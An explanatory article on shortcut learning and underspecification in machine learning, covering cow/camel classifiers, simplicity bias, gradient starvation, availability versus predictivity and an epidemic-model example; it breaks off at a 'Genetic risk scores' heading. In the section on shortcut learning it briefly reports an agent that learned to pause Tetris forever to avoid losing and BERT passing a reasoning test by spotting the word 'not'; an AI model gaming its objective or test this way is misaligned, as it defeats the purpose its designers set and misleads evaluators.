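# Shortcut learning and underspecification as explanations of machine learning failure

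## Explaining a model's failure by its cause

Shortcut learning and underspecification are two explanations for a common failure in machine learning, in which a model scores well on tests but does badly in use. In the shortcut explanation, the model relied on a feature that correlated with the right answer in the training data but that its designers did not want it to use. In the underspecification explanation, the training procedure could have produced many models with nearly the same test score, and nothing in the procedure selected one that would keep working elsewhere. Someone who knows why models fail might be able to predict whether a model will fail before deploying it.

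### Training, testing and data from elsewhere

A machine learning model is a program with many adjustable values, and training sets those values from examples. For an image classifier, each example is a photograph and a label giving the correct answer. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the values to minimise the average error on the training examples. The training pipeline is the whole procedure that turns data into a model, including the choice of architecture and the checks engineers use to pick among candidate models.

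A model may have a low error on its training examples only because it memorised them, so engineers keep some examples back for testing. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes the common practice of splitting the data at random, training on one part and testing on the other. Accuracy on the second part is called held-out accuracy. Because the split is random, both parts are samples from the same source, and a large enough held-out sample gives a sound estimate of how the model will do on further data from that source.

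The statistical argument behind the estimate applies only to data from the same source as the training data, so it does not cover photographs from another country or a different make of camera. Data from the same source are called in-distribution, and data from a different source are called out-of-distribution. Any difference between the training data and the data the model is used on is a distribution shift. Many shifts are harmless, but an engineer cannot tell which ones from a good held-out score.

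Suppose an engineer trains a classifier to tell cows from camels, using photographs in which most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. The engineer wants the classifier to rely on the animal, chiefly its shape, so shape is the core feature. The background also predicts the label, but the task is not about backgrounds, so the association between grass and "cow" is a spurious correlation (researchers define "spurious" in several ways, and the differences matter). A model that classifies by background is using a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues describe real image classifiers that recognise cows on grassland but miss them on a beach.

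Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) illustrates this with a similar case, waterbirds and landbirds. If the task were to sort the birds by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's appearance the spurious one. The paper also separates two origins of spurious correlations. Some exist in the world, as when waterbirds spend more time near water. Others come from how someone gathered the data, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. Knowing the origin helps forecast whether a correlation will hold in new data. Cows will still stand on grass in many places where someone might use the classifier, but there is no reason to expect the signatures in other people's photographs.

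A hypothetical example shows why the held-out score doesn't reveal the problem. Suppose 95% of the engineer's photographs show the animal on its usual background. Model A relies heavily on the background, and Model B ignores it.

| | Usual background | Other background | Held-out accuracy (95% usual) | Accuracy in use (50% usual) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99% | 40% | 96.05% | 69.5% |
| Model B | 96% | 96% | 96% | 96% |

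The last two columns give overall accuracy, calculated as *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*, where *q* is the share of photographs with the usual background, *a* is the accuracy on those and *b* is the accuracy on the rest. The models tie when *q* is 0.95, because the photographs that would separate them make up only a twentieth of the test. When *q* is 0.5, they are more than 26 percentage points apart.

Ordinary training gives no reason to prefer Model B, and would very slightly favour Model A if the same figures held on the training examples. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that ERM's objective takes no account of which features are spurious, so the trained model will favour a spurious feature that tracks the label closely and is easier to learn. An engineer could expose the difference between the models by computing worst-group accuracy, the accuracy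 on the subgroup where a model does worst, which is 40% for Model A and 96% for Model B. But to compute it, someone must have thought that backgrounds might matter and recorded them.

The same formula shows that a shortcut can be harmless. On an inland farm where every cow stands on grass, *q* is 1, and Model A beats Model B by three points. Geirhos and colleagues include failure on other data in their definition of a shortcut, while Steinmann and colleagues define it only by what the model relies on. The second definition is better for predicting failure, because under the first we can say that a model uses a shortcut only after it has failed.

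### Lists by symptom and lists by cause

People who report on failing models mostly sort the failures by how they look: misclassifying objects, treating some groups of people worse than others (bias), or breaking when the input changes a little (brittleness). Geirhos and colleagues collect cases that would fall under several such headings: the classifier that fails to recognise cows away from grass, a captioning system that produces a plausible caption without using the image, a hiring algorithm that favours men, and a language model that seems to reason but scores no better than chance once researchers remove superficial cues from the test. They argue that many of these are symptoms of one underlying problem, and they compare the hoped-for gain to that of Newton's law of gravitation, which connected tides, orbits and falling bodies.

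One symptom can also have several causes. A classifier might call a cow a camel because the cow is on sand, because the picture is blurred, or because the training set contained no cows of that breed. Each cause requires a different repair and implies a different forecast, since blur would produce errors at dusk and reliance on the background would produce them on beaches.

Researchers studying industrial accidents met this problem earlier, with human mistakes. In *Human Error* (1990), the psychologist James Reason distinguished behavioural, contextual and conceptual classifications of error. Busse (2002), in a thesis on accident analysis, reports that behavioural schemes start from what an observer can see, such as a step that an operator left out or an action that wasn't called for. Conceptual schemes start from assumptions about the mental mechanism behind the error, so they rely more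 on theory than on observation. Contextual schemes classify errors by their surroundings. Definitions vary, however. *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics* (2020) also links the contextual class to environment and the conceptual class to cognition, but it links the behavioural class to features of the task. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of a later book, Reason (2008) lists interruptions and stress among the contextual factors. He also observes that an omitted step can originate in forming the plan, remembering it, carrying it out or checking progress, so here too one symptom can have several causes.

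For the classifier, a behavioural entry would be "labelled a cow as a camel", a contextual entry "goes wrong on beaches", and a conceptual entry "decides by the background". The contextual entry indicates that more errors are likely on beaches, but gives no guidance about a cow in a car park or a camel in a green field. The conceptual entry covers both, and implies that the classifier will tend to label the camel a cow, even if nobody has seen that error yet. A list of failures by cause should therefore help predict errors in cases outside the record, if the analyst has identified the causes correctly.

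Jens Rasmussen, another founder of the study of human error, gave a further reason. According to Busse, he observed that an analyst who tries to identify errors in advance from their outward forms alone faces a combinatorial explosion. Any step of a procedure can be missed, done late or done in the wrong order. The equivalent for the classifier would be a separate entry for every combination of animal, background, season and camera angle.

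The history of human error research only partly supports the argument for classifying failures by cause. Massaiu (2006), in *Human error and models of behaviour*, agrees that a classification with no causal model behind it is arbitrary. But he also reports that reliability analysts, whose job is to predict, have centred their schemes on observable omissions and commissions, while investigators of past incidents have been among those who favour deeper causes. The analysts take error rates from published sources or expert estimates and adjust them for working conditions. Evidently, errors can be forecast from their frequencies with little theory of why they happen. Causal knowledge should be useful where conditions are new and the old frequencies no longer apply.

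Causes are also easy to assign after the event. Busse gives the example of an incident report that reads "forgot to check heart monitor". The analyst must choose among inattention, fatigue, haste and stress, but the report gives no basis for choosing. According to Busse, Rasmussen and his colleagues described how the search backwards from an accident stops at something that is familiar enough to pass for an explanation and has a known cure. The search could stop in the same way at "the model used a shortcut". *State of science evolving perspectives on human error* (2021) reports that critics have questioned how much the study of human error helps in understanding accidents. Naming the cause of a past failure is therefore weak evidence that anyone has understood it. A correct forecast is much better evidence, though forecasts vary a good deal in how much they commit the forecaster to.

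### Conditional and unconditional predictions

A conditional prediction has the form "if this correlation changes, this model will fail". For Model A, the prediction is that if cows begin to appear on sand, the model will label many of them as camels. Anyone who knows that the model relies on the background can make this prediction and test it on photographs of cows on sand, without deploying the model. Such a set of photographs is a stress test, an evaluation of one required behaviour that held-out accuracy does not measure.

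Explanations by cause readily produce useful conditional predictions, but these predictions don't establish whether the condition will occur. A dairy company that keeps all its herds on pasture could fully accept the prediction about Model A and still be right to install the model.

An unconditional prediction is a forecast, made before anyone has seen the results, that a named model will fail in a named deployment. Suppose that a coastal farm plans to use Model A, and a site survey suggests that about half the animals there will be on their usual background. The formula gives an accuracy of 69.5%, but both the held-out test and the survey make that figure uncertain. If the engineer's test contained 2,000 photographs, only 100 of them showed an unusual background. An accuracy of 40% measured on 100 photographs has a standard error of about five percentage points, which becomes two and a half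 points in the forecast. The survey matters more, because an error of ten points in its estimate of the backgrounds moves the forecast by about six. A careful forecaster might then predict that Model A will correctly label between 60% and 80% of the first 2,000 photographs from this farm, against 96% on its held-out test. Even this range assumes that nothing else about the farm's photographs makes the animals harder to recognise.

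Such a forecast has to name the model, because models with equal held-out accuracy can perform differently in use. "Cow classifiers fail on beaches" would be right about Model A and wrong about Model B. The forecast also has to name the deployment, because the same model scores above its test accuracy on the inland farm and far below it on the coast. Finally, it has to say how much accuracy will drop. Some loss of accuracy on new data is common, so a forecast that only predicts a drop is likely to be right, but it doesn't help the farm decide whether the drop is tolerable.

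The last requirement is that the forecaster commit to a forecast before seeing the deployment labels, the correct answers for the farm's photographs. The forecaster may use unlabelled photographs from the farm and anything the farmer knows about where the herd goes. Anyone who has the labels can measure the accuracy directly, and can also search the many correlations in the training data for one that happened not to hold at the farm and present it as the cause.

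### Five views of why models fail

Researchers disagree about which cause lies behind these failures, and about whether naming a cause improves on what the ordinary test already shows.

- **Shortcut learning as the common cause.** Geirhos and colleagues hold that many apparently unrelated failures arise because models learn rules that work on the training source and depart from the intended solution.
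- **Underspecified training.** A pipeline can return many models with nearly equal held-out accuracy and different behaviour elsewhere, so that which one an engineer gets may depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, the number that fixes a training run's random choices.
- **Structural mismatch.** The fault lies in a difference between the training data and the use that makes the best model for the one the wrong model for the other, and choosing more carefully among equally accurate models would not remove it.
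- **Accuracy on the line.** Across many models, accuracy on shifted data rises in a straight line with held-out accuracy after a standard rescaling, which suggests that the ordinary test already predicts much of what happens elsewhere.
- **Naming after the fact.** Investigators call a correlation spurious only once a model has failed by relying on it, and in that case the word "shortcut" redescribes the failure without explaining it.

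## The view that shortcut learning is the common cause

Geirhos and colleagues cite failures from well beyond image classification to support their claim of a common cause. An algorithm meant to learn Tetris learned to pause the game, which kept it from losing. BERT, a language model that only seemed to reason, did better than chance at choosing between arguments in one dataset by detecting the word "not".

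This view treats shortcut learning as the common cause of many machine learning failures but allows for other causes. It holds that shortcuts explain some, but not all, unfair decisions by algorithms, and at least partly explain adversarial examples, which are tiny alterations to an input that change a model's answer.

### Four nested sets of decision rules

A decision rule is any way of assigning answers to inputs. Geirhos and colleagues place the possible rules for a task in four sets, each inside the one before it. They illustrate the sets with a small network that has to tell stars from moons in pictures. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right.

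| Set of rules | Example | What rules the example out |
|---|---|---|
| All decision rules | Answer "star" if any pixel is white | The training pictures |
| Rules that fit the training data | Memorise every training picture | Held-out pictures |
| Rules that also pass the held-out test | Go by location, or count white pixels (the moons are smaller) | Pictures with the shapes moved or resized |
| The intended rule | Go by shape | Nothing |

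The network learned to classify the shapes by location. It did well on held-out pictures, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other places. The training pictures contained no evidence that shape was the intended basis, since location predicted the labels equally well. People expect shape to matter because of what they already know about stars and moons.

Which rule a network learns depends on more than the data. A convolutional network could not have used location in this task, because it applies the same filters at every position in an image. Geirhos and colleagues name four things that together make some rules easier to learn than others: the architecture, the training data, the loss function (the measure of error that training minimises) and the optimisation method. Ordinary training allows any feature that separates the classes, so standard image networks can rely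 heavily on texture, and they label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant.

### Animals, students and advice on testing

Animals can also pass a test without the ability it is meant to measure. Rats in one experiment learned to find their way through a maze by smelling the paint, though they appeared to be using subtle differences in colour, which rats see poorly. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a magazine version of the argument, adds the example of four pigeons whose combined answers classified breast cancer images with 99% accuracy, though few people would conclude that the pigeons understood cancer.

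Geirhos and colleagues also compare shortcut learning to the way some students study. They imagine Alice, who has worked to understand Hannibal's campaigns, and Bob, who has memorised the chapter. Bob will do better on an exam that asks how many elephants Hannibal had. Education researchers call his method surface learning, and find that it helps on typical multiple-choice exams but fails on essay questions.

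These cases are good evidence that a high score does not show how the learner achieved it, but weak evidence that rats, students and networks share a mechanism. Blocking is a closer parallel. In blocking, an animal that has learned to expect food after a flash of light sometimes fails to learn a second cue that predicts the food just as well.

The advice drawn from this view is mostly about tests. Researchers should not credit a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its score. One check is to run a baseline that lacks the intended information, such as a model that answers questions about a film it has no access to. If the baseline scores well, the test does not measure understanding of films. Geirhos and colleagues also want out-of-distribution tests to become standard. They say a good one has a clear shift, a well-defined intended solution, and enough difficulty that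 most current models struggle. The Gradient's version proposes replacing such tests with harder ones as models improve.

Requiring tests to be difficult is a sensible way to find faults when time is limited. But when tests are chosen because models fail them, their failure rates will overstate how often models fail in ordinary use. These tests are therefore more useful for exposing shortcuts than for predicting how a model will perform in deployment.

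Geirhos and colleagues write that networks always learn the easiest solution. This helps predict what a network will learn only if researchers can measure how easy a solution is without first watching a network learn it, and much of the later research is about how to do that.

### Simplicity bias

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy the feature allows. If one class has high values of the feature and the other has low values, the boundary needs only one piece. If the classes alternate in five bands along the feature, it needs four. Simplicity bias is the tendency of ordinary training to find models that use the simple features.

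In the best-known experiment by Shah and colleagues, every image joined a handwritten digit to a small colour photograph. One class paired the digit zero with a car, and the other paired the digit one with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then shuffled one half at a time among the images, which broke its link to the label. Shuffling the photographs did not change the networks' answers, but shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance.

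The networks could have learned to classify the photographs, since one of the four reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone. But the digits were a slightly better guide than the photographs, so a learner optimized only for accuracy might also have relied on the digits. This is a weakness in the experiment.

A second experiment, on artificial data, removes that doubt. The simple feature predicted the label for only 95% of examples, while any one of many complex features, in which the classes alternated across seven bands, predicted it every time. Networks trained on this mixture scored about 95% on held-out data and fell to 50% when Shah and colleagues shuffled the simple feature. The same kinds of network reached 100% on data without the simple feature. The bias therefore lowered accuracy by five points even on data from the same source, which is worse than how shortcuts are usually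 described, as passing the held-out test and failing elsewhere. Neither combining several networks nor adversarial training, which trains on inputs altered to cause errors, removed the bias.

These results all came from data built to contain one very simple feature. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that spurious features in real data are also the simple ones. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returned to the digits and photographs and found networks that do use the photographs, by treating the top-ranked components in a spectral analysis as the most important features. So suitable networks exist, but ordinary training does not find them.

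### A worked example of the head start

A linear model shows how such a preference can begin. Suppose the engineer with the cow and camel photographs reduces each photograph to two numbers, one for shape and one for background. The label *y* is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and there are equal numbers of each. Shape, the core feature, always equals *y*. Background is +1 for grass and −1 for sand, and its correlation with the label is 0.9, so it matches the label in 95% of photographs. Because the background fills more of the picture, it enters the model as +3 or −3, while shape enters as +1 or −1.

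The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. A positive total means "cow". Both weights start at zero, and the first small step of training changes each weight in proportion to the average of the label times the input, which is *ar* for a feature with scale *a* and correlation *r*. The feature's contribution to the output is its weight times its input, so its size is proportional to *a* × *ar*, or *a*²*r*. Scale is squared because a larger input makes the weight grow faster and also produces a larger contribution for a given weight.

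This gives 9 × 0.9 = 8.1 for the background and 1 × 1 = 1 for shape. A cow on grass scores 8.1 + 1 = 9.1 in favour of "cow". A cow on sand scores 1 − 8.1 = −7.1, so the model classifies it as a camel, even though shape always predicts the correct label.

What happens later depends on the loss. With squared error (the average squared gap between output and label), the equations for very small steps have an exact solution.

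| Stage of training | Background's contribution | Shape's contribution | Answer for a cow on sand |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 8.1 units | 1 unit | Camel |
| Background at its peak | 0.77 | 0.15 | Camel |
| Nearly eight times as long | 0.48 | 0.48 | Tie |
| End | 0 | 1 | Cow |

(The units in the first row depend on the step size.) Shape eventually outweighs background, but held-out accuracy stays at 95% from the first step until the two are equal. An engineer who saw no improvement for most of that time might reasonably stop training and keep a model that classifies by background.

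*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a similar rule for a class of very wide networks. If α is how often the spurious feature agrees with the label, then early in training the spurious feature is ahead when its strength times (2α − 1) exceeds the core feature's strength. When α is 0.95, 2α − 1 is 0.9, and if strength means scale squared, the comparison is again 8.1 against 1.

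Real networks can show the same order of learning. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks on Colored-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits tinted so that colour correlates with the label. The networks learned colour quickly and came to rely mainly on the digit only later. Random noise in the images strengthened the shortcut, while training on smaller batches weakened it. In their theory, too, networks first learn the features that account for more of the variation in the data, under the assumption that separate parts of the network handle the two features.

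### Gradient starvation

Learning one feature first matters more if it slows the learning of others. Most classifiers are trained with cross-entropy, a loss that for two classes equals log(1 + e^(−*m*)). Here *m* is the margin, the model's output counted as positive when it favours the right answer. An example's effect on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + e^*m*), which is 0.5 when the model is undecided and less than 0.007 at a margin of 5. Once the model can use the background to classify most photographs with a large margin, those photographs hardly affect training, even though the model could still have learned something from the shapes in them.

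*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, for the case where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues defined it more generally, saying that one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained model's response to the second. They proved that this happens in a simplified network with two coupled features of unequal strength, and also showed it with points on a plane. When two curved groups of points overlapped slightly in the horizontal direction, a network learned a curved boundary that used both directions. After a small shift opened a narrow gap between the groups, the network learned to separate them by horizontal position alone, with a boundary very close to the points.

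Pezeshki and colleagues borrow a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network trained on the book can learn chess or learn to follow the arrows. In their view, the problem is that once the network follows the arrows, training no longer pushes it to learn chess, not that following them is harmful in itself.

The proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large outputs so that examples keep contributing to training even after the model can classify them from one feature. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the task was to tell blond from dark hair, and blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images. Ordinary training gave 94.6% accuracy overall and 40.4% on the worst group. Adding the penalty lowered overall accuracy to 91.6% and raised worst-group accuracy to 83.2%.

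Their Colored-MNIST result is weaker evidence for starvation, although the penalty raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so shape can predict at most 75% of them, while colour agreed with 80% to 90% of the training labels. A model that simply followed the better predictor would also have chosen colour. The researchers acknowledge that they tuned every method on the test data. A more informative follow-up check gave the models only colour to go on and reversed its link to the label. The ordinary and penalised models both scored 9.4%, so the penalty had left the colour rule in place while allowing the network to learn the digits too.

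Gradient starvation can also be useful. If the dominant feature is as predictive in use as it was in training, neglecting the weaker features may protect a model from overfitting.

### Why the preference can last

In the worked example, the core feature eventually outweighed the shortcut. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that simplicity bias describes early training but does not explain why a model fails to rely on a more predictive feature later. They studied tasks in which the core feature determines the label exactly, so a model could reach zero error without any shortcut.

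In one experiment, a linear model received a core feature at scale 1 that perfectly predicted the label, a shortcut at scale 10 that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and 298 inputs of pure noise. After training on 1,000 examples with cross-entropy, the model classified all of them correctly. In the test data, the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, and accuracy was below 40%. Training for 50,000 passes through the data did not bring test accuracy above chance.

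When a linear model can separate the classes, many solutions classify every training example correctly. Gradient descent on cross-entropy moves towards the one that gives every example at least a fixed margin with the smallest possible weights, measured by the sum of their squares. This favours large-scale features, which need smaller weights to have the same effect. In the cow example, a background weight of 1/3 moves the output as far as a shape weight of 1, but adds only a ninth as much to the sum of squares. A model that relies on the background gets the unusual photographs wrong, and if background and shape are its only inputs, it can correct these errors only by using shape. If it also has noise inputs, it can instead memorise the pattern of noise in each unusual photograph. Puli and colleagues prove that combining the shortcut with memorisation needs smaller weights than any linear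 solution that relies more on the core feature, provided that the exceptions are few, the shortcut's scale is large and there are enough noise inputs.

Shortcuts can persist without noise in the labels, but the proof requires noise in the inputs. Puli and colleagues note that an earlier analysis without input noise concluded that training learns only the core feature. Assuming noisy inputs seems reasonable for image classifiers, since photographs contain much irrelevant detail. Surplus parameters do not explain the shortcut learning here, because the model had fewer weights than training examples.

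They then tested losses that discourage unequal margins. On Waterbirds, a dataset of bird images pasted onto land or water backgrounds, worst-group accuracy rose from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%, averaged over two runs. Spectral decoupling did best on Waterbirds, but because it both limits starvation and evens out margins, we can't infer from its success which mechanism was responsible.

The worst-group accuracy of ordinary training also depended on its settings. On CelebA, changing the learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) moved it by more than 20 points. The best setting reached 72.8%, while Pezeshki and colleagues report 40.4% for ordinary training on the same task, though other details may differ between the studies. A forecast of how far a network trained in the usual way will rely on a shortcut needs to take these settings into account.

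The core feature may never recover if it is also complex. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a label that depends on whether two inputs match, so neither input is informative alone. When a simple spurious feature is correlated with the label as strongly as possible, it eventually suppresses the core feature.

### Shortcuts across a network's layers

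A network that relies on backgrounds might have lost the information about shape, or might still contain it but give it little weight. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, investigated this layer by layer. They divided four kinds of image network into six blocks each, from input to output. They also made a clean version of every dataset, in which the spurious feature was unrelated to the label, and a skewed version, in which it nearly always agreed with the label. The spurious features were backgrounds in Waterbirds, a handwritten digit blended into the corner of small photographs, and gender in CelebA.

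On Waterbirds with the stronger skew, a network called ResNet-18 had an error rate on clean test images of 2.1% after clean training and 18.2% after skewed training. To find out which blocks were responsible for the extra 16 points, Tsoy and Konstantinov trained hybrid networks. Some blocks learned from clean images and the rest from skewed ones, with all blocks adapting to each other as training went on. This gave two measures:

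- Spurious feature encoding is the part of the extra error that disappears when the chosen blocks learn from clean images and the others from skewed images.
- Core feature forgetting is the part that remains when the chosen blocks learn from skewed images and the others from clean images.

No single block accounted for all of the encoding or all of the forgetting. In the experiment with blended digits, the block with the largest share of encoding accounted for between 49% and 76% of it across the four architectures. The shares within a network usually added up to more than 100%, so the blocks' effects overlap and can't be cleanly separated. When the researchers added blocks cumulatively from the input upwards, encoding came mostly from the middle of the network and forgetting mostly from the end. The first block contributed little in these networks, so the effects were spread unevenly.

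When every block of ResNet-18 except the final layer was trained on skewed Waterbirds images, and the final layer on clean ones, only about a third of the extra error remained. The earlier blocks still held most of the information needed to recognise the birds. This counts against a strong reading of gradient starvation, in which the network never learns the core feature. But these networks had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and may have learned to recognise birds there.

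Where the shortcut formed depended on the dataset and the architecture. The two measures helped predict which blocks would benefit from changing the learning rate or from freezing, but not which would benefit from changing the weight decay. Repairs to particular layers will probably have to be designed case by case.

### Predictivity and availability

Scale, simplicity and frequency all make a feature easier to learn. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) groups such influences under the term "availability", which is how easily a model can extract a feature from the input. The paper distinguishes availability from predictivity, which is how reliably a feature indicates the training label.

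To vary a feature's predictiveness and availability separately, they generated artificial examples from two hidden quantities, a core feature and a shortcut. The core feature alone gave the right answer 90% of the time, and the shortcut was usually somewhat less accurate. They made a feature more available by amplifying it, or less available by passing it through layers of a random network that scrambled it. They compared each trained model with the statistically best classifier for the same data, because some use of an imperfect feature can be correct when it carries extra information. They define a model's shortcut bias as its reliance on the shortcut minus the best classifier's reliance on it.

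Networks with hidden layers relied too much on the more available feature, and when it was amplified enough, they favoured it even if it was less predictive. Deeper networks were more biased. ResNet-18 showed the same bias on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the information. It favoured the larger object, even when that object was less predictive. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the animal does, so size alone could explain part of the preference for grass over cows.

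Linear models showed little of this bias, and by a theorem in the paper, linear networks have none. That fits the worked example, where the background led early and then faded. It also fits the lasting bias that Puli and colleagues found in a linear model, since their data contained noise inputs and the theorem's data do not. For a wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a standard nonlinear component, a second theorem gives an approximate rule for the direction of the bias, though not its size. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of scale and class separation, and class separation increases with predictivity. By this rule, a shortcut that is right 85% of the time needs only about 1.24 times the scale of a core feature that is right 90% of the time for the network to be more sensitive to the shortcut.

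Hermann and colleagues also trained networks on Waterbirds, keeping the bird's shape 99% predictive and varying how predictive the background was. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds against the wrong background dropped much faster than the best classifier's would have. They concluded that the background must be more available than the bird. Taken alone, that reasoning is circular, because it infers availability from the reliance it is supposed to explain. Their next step avoids this problem because its results could have been predicted before training. Accuracy on the birds improved when they enlarged the bird, removed patches of background or took away the background's colour.

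### Which features a model will prefer

The view can therefore be used to predict which features a network will prefer. When two features both predict the training labels, an ordinarily trained network should rely more on the one that is larger, simpler or more frequent, and more than its predictivity justifies. From the photographs alone, an engineer could predict that the cow classifier would rely heavily on the background, and that cropping the photographs closely around the animals would reduce this reliance. These predictions apply to typical training runs, ignoring variation between random seeds, and they do not show how much reliance it takes to cause errors.

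Direct comparisons of features give this view some support. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on images in which several cues predicted the label equally well. In pictures of simple shapes, the networks strongly favoured colour, and among the other cues one network favoured scale, then shape, then orientation. In photographs of faces, networks tended to use ethnicity ahead of gender and age, which the researchers connect to the preference for colour.

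The amount of data can change which feature a network favors. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as an attempt to describe the labels in as few bits as possible, counting both the rule and its exceptions. A more complex rule is better only when it saves more bits on exceptions than it adds. Suppose that classifying by shape takes 10,000 more bits to describe than classifying by background. A background that is right 95% of the time leaves about 0.29 bits of uncertainty per label, so shape becomes the better choice after roughly 35,000 photographs. If the background is always right, shape never becomes the better choice, however many photographs there are. Marty and colleagues found that networks on a partly artificial benchmark moved from simple to complex features in the order the theory predicts. Geirhos and colleagues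 observed that larger datasets rarely get rid of shortcuts, and the theory suggests this is because more data helps only if it contains enough exceptions.

Availability and predictivity are harder to measure when features interact. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) proposes a numerical measure of availability and finds that it rises with the feature's correlation with the label, so availability and predictivity are not fully separate in practice. When a dataset has several shortcuts, the measure misses those that the network learns later. In Waterbirds, where a large majority of the birds are landbirds, belonging to that majority acted as an additional shortcut.

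Predictions about which features a network will prefer also cover only the features that someone has thought to compare. In the face experiment, the networks reached 100% accuracy on images where all the cues agreed, but none of the three labelled cues was enough to explain that score. Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks were using another, unlabelled shortcut.

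## The view that underspecified training is a separate cause

Forecasts about which features a network will prefer describe a typical training run. But an engineer deploys one particular model, and a second run of the same procedure might have produced one that relies much less on the background. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argue in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that this arbitrariness is itself an important cause of failure. It can cause failures even when the training data suit the intended use.

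### Models with the same test score

The 2022 journal version by D'Amour and colleagues defines an underspecified pipeline in terms of models with equally strong test performance. To make this exact, let *R*(*f*) be the error rate of a model *f* on data from the training source, and *R*\* the lowest rate the pipeline can reach. The near-optimal set contains every model the pipeline could return with *R*(*f*) ≤ *R*\* + ε, where ε is a small tolerance. With a tolerance of a tenth of a point, the set includes both Model A and Model B, the cow classifiers in the first section, although only Model B would do well on the coastal farm.

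Statisticians already called such a collection a Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Related research on "predictive multiplicity" concerns equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. Both ideas are about data from the training source, as Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) explain in *Predicting is not Understanding*. D'Amour and colleagues instead study how the tied models behave on other data.

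This account overlaps with that of Geirhos and colleagues, in which rules other than the intended one also pass the held-out test. Underspecification is one reason the pipeline did not exclude the shortcut a model learned. D'Amour and colleagues add that models from two runs of the same pipeline can learn different shortcuts.

To show that underspecification is a separate cause, researchers have to rule out structural mismatch, in which the training data reward the wrong rule. If mismatch were the whole problem, identically trained models should all fail in the same way, whereas an underspecified pipeline should produce models that have equal held-out accuracy but fail differently. Researchers can check this by training the same pipeline several times, changing only something arbitrary such as the random seed, and comparing the resulting models on a stress test.

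D'Amour and colleagues look for three properties in the results. The models should differ more on the stress test than on held-out data. Held-out accuracy should predict differences on the stress test poorly, because otherwise the models were not tied and the tolerance was too loose. The differences should also be systematic, not the effect of a small test.

### The epidemic example

Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. The standard model divides a population of *N* people into susceptible (*S*), infected (*I*) and recovered (*R*). Its two parameters are the transmission rate β and the average number of days *D* that a person stays infectious.

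- d*S*/d*t* = −β*SI*/*N*
- d*I*/d*t* = β*SI*/*N* − *I*/*D*
- d*R*/d*t* = *I*/*D*

At first almost everyone is susceptible, so *S*/*N* is close to 1 and the second equation becomes d*I*/d*t* ≈ (β − 1/*D*)*I*. Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/*D*. Early case counts determine this rate but barely constrain β and *D* separately.

The later course of the epidemic depends on both β and *D*. Infections peak when d*I*/d*t* = 0, which happens when *S*/*N* has fallen to 1/(β*D*). The product β*D*, usually written *R*₀, is the number of people one early case infects. Dividing the second equation by the first gives d*I*/d*S* = −1 + *N*/(*R*₀*S*). Integrating from the start of the epidemic gives *I*/*N* = 1 − *S*/*N* + ln(*S*/*N*)/*R*₀. At the peak, *S*/*N* is 1/*R*₀, so the infected share is 1 − (1 + ln *R*₀)/*R*₀.

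Suppose one disease has a short infectious period and another a long one.

| | Short infectious period | Long infectious period |
|---|---|---|
| Duration *D* | 5 days | 20 days |
| Transmission rate β | 0.4 a day | 0.25 a day |
| Early growth, β − 1/*D* | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 a day | 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.2 a day |
| *R*₀ = β*D* | 2 | 5 |
| Share infected at the peak | 1 − (1 + 0.693)/2 = 15.3% | 1 − (1 + 1.609)/5 = 47.8% |

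In a city of a million people with ten initial cases, either disease would have infected roughly 4,000 people by day 30. The number of people infected at once would peak at 153,000 for the first disease and 478,000 for the second. A health department whose model fit the first month perfectly could still misjudge the number of beds it needs by a factor of three.

D'Amour and colleagues generated their case counts from the epidemic model itself, so the model was correct and the true parameters were among the best fits. They then fitted β and *D* by gradient descent. The pair they obtained depended on the starting value of *D*, and some of the resulting forecasts differed by orders of magnitude at the peak. The early counts could not have corrected this. Epidemiologists deal with the problem by using other evidence to constrain *D*, such as studies of how the virus behaves in patients.

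### Genetic risk scores

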